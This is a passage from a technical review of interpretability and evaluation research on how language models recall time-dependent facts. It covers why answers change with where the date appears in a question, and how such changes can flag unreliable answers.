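In *PRISM Edit*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about the subject. They wanted to update facts inside a model without erasing the old ones, so that it could name the current US president and still answer correctly about 2023. To see where the date matters, they traced the subject's tokens and the date's tokens separately in Llama 3 8B, using 500 dated facts that the model answered correctly.

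The method adds random noise to the subject or the date, which spoils the answer, and then restores one internal value at a time to see how much of the right answer's probability returns. With noise on the subject, restoring the output of the layer-4 MLP at the subject's last token raised the probability by 0.55 on average. With noise on the date, restoring the MLPs there had almost no effect. The state at the subject's name was also nearly the same for two different dates, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 in layers 4 to 8, where 1 means the two states point in the same direction.

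Huang and colleagues conclude that a model first retrieves the subject without regard to time and applies the date later. In their results, attention carries the date to the last token mainly around layers 10 to 15, and the subject arrives there at about layer 16. This is consistent with the direct route and makes the subject-mediated one unlikely.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks. A cosine similarity of 0.97 sounds like near-identity, but two states of equal length with that similarity still differ by

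√(2 − 2 × 0.97) ≈ 0.24

or about a quarter of their length. That could be enough to favour one answer over another. The layers differ too. Huang and colleagues measured similarity in layers 4 to 8, while the patches by Niwa and colleagues worked best in the middle layers, after the date had had more opportunity to change the name's state.

Huang and colleagues also don't state the word order of the tracing prompts. This matters because if the date came after the subject in some prompts, causal attention alone would prevent the date from affecting the subject there. The patching experiments covered four models, always put the date first, and measured the effect on the answer directly, so their results are better evidence about date-first prompts.

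The two studies also differ on which layers the direct route operates in. Huang and colleagues took a model to which they had already added new facts and cut the link from the date to the last token in different layers. Cutting it in layers 2 to 8 reduced the share of facts for which the model got both the current and the past answer right, from 74% to 23%. Cutting it in layers 9 to 15 had no effect on that share, although their own tracing had found most of the transfer there. Niwa and colleagues found almost the reverse, with little damage in the earliest layers and more from the middle onwards.

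The edited facts may explain this because their questions distinguished periods with phrases such as "Prior to 2027" and "From 2027 onward", so the model only had to identify which side of a boundary the question was about. Choosing the right club for a particular year may require more computation in later layers. The result is also weaker evidence about ordinary recall because it comes from 100 facts in one edited model.

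In another experiment relevant to the capacity question, Huang and colleagues searched for a single state that would make the model give the new answer for a current date or no date, and the old answer for a past date. They placed it at the subject's last token in layer 8. The model then answered correctly in all three cases for 98 of 100 facts, compared with 4 when they left the original state unchanged.

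One state can therefore support at least two answers, with the date used to select between them elsewhere or later in the computation. This is evidence against a very strict limit on how much a state can hold. But the researchers constructed that state, and one that arises naturally may be less well organised. Two answers are also far fewer than the forty-odd possible answers to a question about who was president of the United States.

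### Heads and features that respond to dates

If the date affects the answer mainly through attention, some attention heads might specialise in handling dates. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for such heads in three small chat models. They estimated how much each part of a model contributed to its answer, kept the parts that mattered, and compared those kept for dated facts with those kept for timeless ones, such as the number of sides of a triangle. In Llama 2 7B, two heads in layers 15 and 18 were kept for nearly all the dated facts and for none of the timeless ones. The researchers call these *temporal heads*.

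Switching the heads off lowered the average probability of the right answer for dated facts, while the other scores hardly changed.

| Model | Heads switched off | Dated facts | Timeless facts | General questions (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% | 46.8 → 46.2 |

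The heads clearly do something specific to time, but most of the right answer's probability remains without them, so they can't be the only route for the date. This fits the finding that several routes contribute at once. The heads also responded, less strongly, to "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", which suggests that they handle more than four-digit numbers. Park and colleagues identified the Llama 2 heads from only eight dated subjects in three years, so other heads could be important for other facts.

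Niwa and colleagues ran a narrower test, which may explain why their result seems to contradict this. They selected the heads whose attention to the name changed most with the year and removed what those heads carried from the name to the last token. This changed the top answer on only 2–5% of prompts, compared with 52–67% when they did the same to the heads most sensitive to the relation, such as "played for". They left intact whatever the heads carried from the date itself, while Park and colleagues switched their heads off entirely. A head that carries the year straight to the last token could therefore matter in Park and colleagues' experiment but not in Niwa and colleagues'.

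Park and colleagues also put the date before the subject, so the attention heads they identified could belong to either route. These heads' attention patterns connected the year with the subject, which fits the subject-mediated route, but Huang and colleagues cite the same heads as evidence for a direct path to the last token.

*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026) examines the MLPs instead. A single number inside an MLP often responds to several unrelated things. A *transcoder* is a larger substitute for an MLP, trained to give the same output with only a few parts active at a time. Those parts, called *features*, are usually easier to interpret than those numbers.

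In Gemma 2 2B, 31 features in layers 4 to 7 were active for every year tested, and about 40 were specific to each individual year from 2020 to 2024. Some of the year-specific features responded to events as well as numbers, including one for the coronavirus pandemic. Reversing the 31 general features reduced the overlap with the expected answers for 2020 from 0.91 to 0.38, on a scale where 1 is a complete match. Reversing 31 randomly chosen features reduced it to 0.74. With the general features reversed, the model gave the answer for the stated year less often, and the answer it gave instead was often not the most recent one either.

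Govindan and colleagues also tested questions with the date at the end, which the other studies of internal computations did not do. They report that reversing the features again moved the answers away from the stated year in all three models. These features therefore seem to help a model recognise a year wherever it appears in the question. The test doesn't show how information about the year then moves through the model, because the researchers looked for features at the year's own tokens and didn't trace how attention used them.

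Govindan and colleagues also found influential features in layer 14 of Gemma 2, whereas Park and colleagues' method found temporal heads in that model only in layers 0, 2 and 7. Govindan and colleagues present this as a disagreement, but heads and MLP features do different jobs, so attention can move the year in early layers while MLPs continue to process it in later ones. That would also fit the finding that upper-layer MLPs are important in the direct route, although those MLPs were at the last token rather than at the year.

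### Rival explanations

The position effect could have causes that don't involve the state at the name. For example, models may have seen date-first wording more often. Histories and biographies contain many sentences like "In 2006, he joined Manchester City", and a question that opens the same way may help a model recall them. But people who type questions probably put the date last more often, which would favour the other order. To test whether frequency matters, researchers could count both patterns in the training text of a fully open model and compare the counts with its accuracy on each wording.

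Reduced ambiguity could also explain the gain, since moving the date to the front can remove an unintended reading of a question. It can't explain a gain on carefully written questions about office holders, so testing only those would rule it out.

The effect of distance is harder to assess. A date-last question puts the year closest to the answer, which should help if nearness matters, but a date-first question puts the name and the relation there, and those may be more important to keep close. The difference is only a few tokens, and chat models usually have an end-of-message marker and other standard tokens between the question and the answer. Adding the same neutral sentence after both versions would reduce the relative difference in distance, so any effect of distance should shrink.

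Frequency seems the most serious rival explanation, because it requires no assumption about how much a state can hold. The control that puts the date on a separate line could help to distinguish it from the closed-route explanation. Placing "Year asked about: 2019" above or below an unchanged question makes the wording equally unusual in both versions, but the model can use the year when processing the name only if the year is above.

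The place control is less useful for this purpose. Moving "in France" to the front lets the model use the country when it processes "prime minister", just as moving the date to the front lets it use the year. Equal effects for place and date would therefore fit the closed-route explanation.

### Asking the question twice

When a question ends with a date, repeating the question gives the model a second chance to combine the subject with the date. In "Who was the American president in 2019? Who was the American president in 2019?", the second "president" comes after the first "2019", so the year can affect how the model represents that word.

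| Explanation | Advantage of date-first when the question appears twice | Where the advantage should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity at the subject | Mostly disappears | Subjects with many past answers |
| Commoner wording | Remains | Wordings that are much commoner with the date first |
| Ambiguity | Remains | Questions in which the date could describe a noun |
| Distance from the answer | Remains | Long questions |

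Repetition might also help just by giving the model more tokens to process. A good control is "Who was the American president? Who was the American president in 2019?" It also repeats the subject, but neither copy comes after the date. If the full repetition closes the gap between the two orders and this version doesn't, the improvement probably comes from giving the subject access to the date.

The model's own answer can have the same effect. If it replies "The American president in 2019 was Donald Trump", it writes "president" after the question's date and can use the year when it processes that word. It can't do this if it replies with only the name. Asking for only the name in one test and a full sentence in another would show whether the order matters less when the answer repeats the subject.

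If the limited-capacity hypothesis is right, reasoning before the answer should also shrink the position effect. But listing several presidents and checking their dates could correct errors from any other cause too. Plain repetition is the more informative test because it adds less than reasoning does.

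## What a changed answer shows about reliability and knowledge

Suppose a model answers "Nawaz Sharif" to "Who was the prime minister of Pakistan in 1992?" and "Benazir Bhutto" to "In 1992, who was the prime minister of Pakistan?" At least one answer is wrong, so a user has good reason to doubt both. However, a model may have stored a fact in its parameters and still fail to produce it, so concluding that the model doesn't know who held the office requires separate evidence.

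### Flips as a sign of error

The invented test of 100 pairs shows how much a flip can reveal about a single answer. We assume the user sees only the date-last answer, and the date-first question serves as a check.

| Result of the check | Pairs | Date-last answer right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 52 | 30 | 58% |
| Different answer | 48 | 8 | 17% |
| All pairs | 100 | 38 | 38% |

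When moving the date changes the model's answer, the chance that its date-last answer is wrong rises from 62% to 83%. Treating each change as a sign of error would catch 40 of the 62 wrong answers but also flag eight right ones. It would miss the other 22 wrong answers because the model made the same mistake in both orders.

Those percentages depend on invented counts. But for any model, if each question has a single right answer, at least half of the answers in flipped pairs are wrong, because at most one answer in each pair can be right. There is no such minimum for matching pairs, whose answers could all be right or all be wrong.

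Strong models flip less often, but each flip changes the odds of an error more. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 pairs right in both orders, two right only with the date last, two right only with the date first, and one wrong in the same way twice. Its date-last accuracy is 97%. If the answer flips, the chance that the date-last answer is wrong rises from 3% to 50%, and checking the four flipped pairs would uncover two of the three date-last errors. At 50%, it would still be an overstatement to call the date-last answer in a flipped pair "probably wrong".

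### Errors that don't flip

Agreement can mislead when a model repeats one famous name for different years, as Mistral-7B did when it named Sharif for 1970, 1995 and 2010 as well as 1992. Moving the year to another position in the question may never change that answer. Asking about another year can expose the problem, though it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

Repeating the question can miss confident errors too. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, so most repeats would produce the same wrong answer.

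One study sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The questions asked for spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, often of obscure subjects, so the share should be much lower for questions about heads of state. But when all the samples are wrong, agreement among them only makes a wrong answer look more reliable.

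### Predicting errors from rewordings

Wallat and colleagues also report that a selection of their eight tests can be used to assess automatically how robust a model is on users' questions as they come in. A service has no reference answer for a new question, but comparing the model's answers to several versions of the question could give a warning that they may be unreliable.

A flip is useful as a warning only if it identifies wrong answers more accurately than guessing. If half of a model's answers are wrong, a guess about whether any one of them is wrong will be correct half the time. In the invented test, flips flag 65% of the wrong date-last answers and leave 79% of the right ones unflagged, which would give 72% accuracy if right and wrong answers were equally common. Real flips may well be a weaker signal than these invented counts suggest.

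Combining several tests also makes it hard to tell how much the position of the date contributes. One could find out by predicting errors from the date-order test alone, then from all the tests together, and comparing the two sets of predictions on new questions.

### Repeated answers and entropy

A developer could instead ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary. *Semantic entropy* groups answers with the same meaning before measuring their spread:

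*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. If a model gives ten answers, five "Manchester City", three "Man City" and two "Inter Milan", treating the first two names as one group gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. Counting all three strings separately gives 1.49 bits, which makes the model look much less certain than it is. Ten identical answers have zero entropy, whether they are right or wrong.

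Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, combine the spread of the model's token probabilities with its sensitivity to temperature. They argue that rewording tests capture only the instability that prompt changes cause. Their approach could reveal a near-tie between answers before rewording exposes it, but it requires token probabilities, which many closed services don't provide.

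These signals have different costs and miss different errors.

| Check | Answers needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in both orders | Two | Errors that are the same in both orders |
| Repeat one wording | Two or more | Errors that this wording produces every time |
| Semantic entropy | Several, plus a comparison of their meanings | The same errors as repeating one wording |
| Token entropy | One, with its probabilities | Confident errors (and it can mistake varied phrasing for doubt) |

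If a model always answers Real Madrid when the date comes last in the question and Juventus when it comes first, repeating either version would show no variation, but asking once in each order would reveal the problem. If the model instead gives two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% in both orders, one answer from each order would match 52% of the time by chance. With a budget of ten answers, a sensible split is five in each order, which can detect both kinds of instability.

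The results in *Inside-Out* suggest that asking a model the same question many times and choosing its most common answer is a poor way to correct answers to hard factual questions. With 1,000 sampled answers, this method had an average accuracy of 22.0%, compared with 21.2% for a single answer built from the most probable token at each step. For Gemma 2, accuracy fell slightly. Most of the samples were probably unnecessary for finding the most common answer, since the later ones added hardly any new answers.

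That result is about choosing an answer. Variation among the samples could still be a sign that an answer is unreliable, even if the most common answer is no better. A fair comparison of methods of detecting unreliable answers would give each method the same number of answers to the same questions, then count how many errors each one catches for a given number of false alarms.

### What it takes to know a fact

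The argument that a changed answer shows missing knowledge assumes that knowing a fact doesn't depend on how a question is worded. Someone who knows that Sharif was prime minister in 1992 can say so wherever the year appears in the question. On this view, a model that can answer only one version has shown that it can respond to that version, but not that it knows the fact.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, build this idea into their definition of knowledge, but they separate knowledge from storage. For each question *q*, they collect eight answers and calculate

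*g*(*q*) = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

A model *encodes* a fact if *g*(*q*) is above one half for at least one prompt that closely resembles the source text. It *knows* the fact if *g*(*q*) is above one half for every question in a set that varies the wording and direction of the question. For example, a direct question asks where the band Oasis played their first show, and the reverse question asks which band played their first show at the Boardwalk club.

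On this definition, a changed answer that persists when the questions are repeated can show that a model doesn't know a fact, even though the fact may still be stored in the model's parameters.

In a test of 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% when they answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11–12%. In models designed to reason, reasoning made 40–65% of the encoded but unknown facts known, compared with 5–20% of the facts that hadn't passed the encoding test.

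There is good evidence that a wrong answer often doesn't mean the model lacks the fact, especially if the fact is obscure. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages, almost as many as the 99.5% from the most-visited ones. But it could recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

However, much of the failure comes from reversing the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on the direct questions and 74% on the reverse ones. A fact counted as known only if the model recalled it on both. Moving a date doesn't reverse a question, so the direct figure is the closer comparison.

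Calderon and colleagues also compared wordings close to the source with more natural ones, and found no significant effect in 104 statistical tests. But these tests compared overall performance, so individual answers may still have changed. A model can be equally accurate with both wordings but get different facts right, just as it can be equally accurate with both date orders even when many of its answers flip.

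### Answers that a model stores but doesn't give

*Inside-Out* looks for stored facts more directly. For each question, it pairs every right answer with every wrong one and calculates the share of pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. The ranking can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability it gives each answer, or from a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers.

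The probe ranked answers better than any outward score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

The probe's successes are unlikely to be luck. If a question had 50 wrong candidates, a random ranking would put the right answer first only about 2% of the time. However, the probe may have learned to recognise plausible answers rather than stored facts, since it was trained on about 2,000 other questions with answers marked right or wrong. Some wrong candidates were improbable samples, which might be easy to reject on plausibility alone. But the probe also had to reject the wrong answers that the model preferred, so plausibility probably explains only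 some of its successes.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) got a model to correctly answer some questions it had missed, without changing the questions. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a corrected version of SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second set of factual questions. Part of the gain could come from switching to the reasoning mode, but repeating the sentence also gave higher accuracy than using it once. The repeated sentence contained no facts, so the extra computation must have helped the model use facts it had already stored.

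These experiments show that a model can have trouble retrieving an answer it has stored, but they don't show that this is the usual reason an answer changes when the date does. None of them changed the date in a question. Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that don't change over time, and *Inside-Out* used one wording per question.

The closest evidence on dated facts comes from TimeStress, where Ammar Khodja and colleagues found that the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B was 3.6 times as robust as the base version. Training to follow instructions usually adds little historical knowledge, so it may have made stored dates easier for the model to use. However, both versions scored low, and every question began with the date.

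The kind of flip also matters. In the invented test, only 18 of the 48 flips include a right answer. The other 30 are pairs of different wrong answers, which give no sign that the model has stored the right one. Even a right answer can be a guess. A model that picked at random among three prime ministers would be right in exactly one of the two orders 44% of the time.

Asking each version several times helps to separate an effect of wording from guessing. Eight right answers out of eight with the date first and none out of eight with the date last would be strong evidence that the wording matters. Three right answers with the date first and two with the date last would look more like guessing.

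### Memorised strings

A model that consistently answers one wording of a question correctly still may not know the answer. Its training text may contain the words "In 1992, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif" many times. The model could then continue that string after a question that opens with "In 1992" without having stored any usable connection between Sharif, the office and the year. It would fail when the date comes last because it had learned only a sequence of words, which that wording doesn't trigger, rather than because it couldn't retrieve a stored fact.

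A model can pass the encoding test in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by reciting a passage, because the test gives it the original text leading up to the answer, with a median length of 100 words. Calderon and colleagues accept this and describe their approach as measuring encoding through memorisation. The 95–98% of facts counted as encoded may therefore include many that a model can recite but can't use in any other way.

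Their strongest evidence for something more flexible is that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. They take this to mean that a model has stored the connection in both directions and only fails to recall it. But when "Oasis" is one of the options, the model could also start from the band's name and check whether it leads to the Boardwalk, which requires the connection in only one direction.

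The gains from reasoning are also ambiguous, because a model could write out a memorised passage and read the answer from it. The "Let me think." experiment avoids that problem, since the filler contains no part of any passage. But the experiment used only one wording of each question, so it can't show that the model could use the fact more widely.

When a model answers correctly with the date in one position but not the other, a researcher could test the two explanations by asking more questions about the same fact. For the Sharif example, the new questions might put the date in the middle, ask about March 1992, or ask who headed the government instead of who was prime minister. If the model gets most of them right, it probably stores the fact in a usable form. If it answers only the original date-first question correctly, a memorised string is the better explanation.

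Whether the cause is a retrieval problem or a memorised string, the answer is unreliable for a user. The difference matters more to a developer, because reasoning or further training on how to answer questions might help with a retrieval problem, while a memorised string may require training text that states the fact in more varied ways.

### Training a model to agree with itself

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning that rewards right answers can teach reasoning models to recall stored facts better. It also found that explicitly telling these models to think step by step improved their recall, so they don't do their best reasoning for recall by default.

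Training that rewards only agreement is riskier. *Flip-Flop Consistency* describes a method that takes a model's majority answer across several wordings of a question and trains the model to give that answer to all of them. No one supplies the right answer, so if three wordings produce the same mistake and one produces the right answer, training pushes the model towards the mistake.

Suppose each of three wordings independently gets the right answer with probability *p*, and otherwise the same wrong answer. The majority is right with probability

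*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

This gives 65% at *p* = 60%, so training towards the majority would help, but only 35% at *p* = 40%, where training would make things worse. If the wrong answers differ from one another, the right answer can win with fewer votes, so the method is more promising for scattered errors than for stable ones.

A model can become more consistent on dated questions, too, and still repeat many wrong answers. After Bajpai and Chakraborty's training raised agreement, about two-thirds of the matching answers were still wrong.

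Consistency training can also make flips less useful as a warning. Suppose it made the invented model give the same wrong answer twice in each of the 30 pairs where it had given two different wrong answers. Agreement would rise from 52% to 82% with no change in accuracy, but only 37% of the matching answers would be right, down from 58%. A developer who trains for consistency should therefore check accuracy among matching answers as well as overall.

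### What to do after a flip

A user who cares about an answer can ask the question in both orders, in separate conversations. If the answers differ, there is little reason to prefer the date-first one, since putting the date first gained only about one point on average. Asking a third time and taking the majority shows which answer the model gives more often, but that answer may still be wrong.

Switching on reasoning is a sensible next step, but a model may invent facts as it reasons. *Thinking to Recall* used a model with web search to check the facts in each reasoning trace, and found that traces with invented facts were more likely to end in a wrong answer. Choosing traces without invented facts improved accuracy, although anyone who can search for every intermediate fact could usually search for the answer itself.

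A product can also decline to answer after a flip. In the invented test, answering only when both orders give the same answer would raise accuracy from 38% to 58%, but it would also withhold eight right answers. Whether 58% is good enough depends on how much harm mistakes do. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right answer does good, the product would do better to withhold the matching answers too.

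Looking up the flipped questions is more useful than refusing to answer them. If a search is right 90% of the time, looking up the 48 flipped questions and keeping the model's answers to the other 52 would give about 73 right answers out of 100. Looking up 48 random questions would give about 63, and looking up all 100 would give 90. For important questions, it is therefore better to look up every answer and check that the source gives the office-holder for the year in question, not just the current one.
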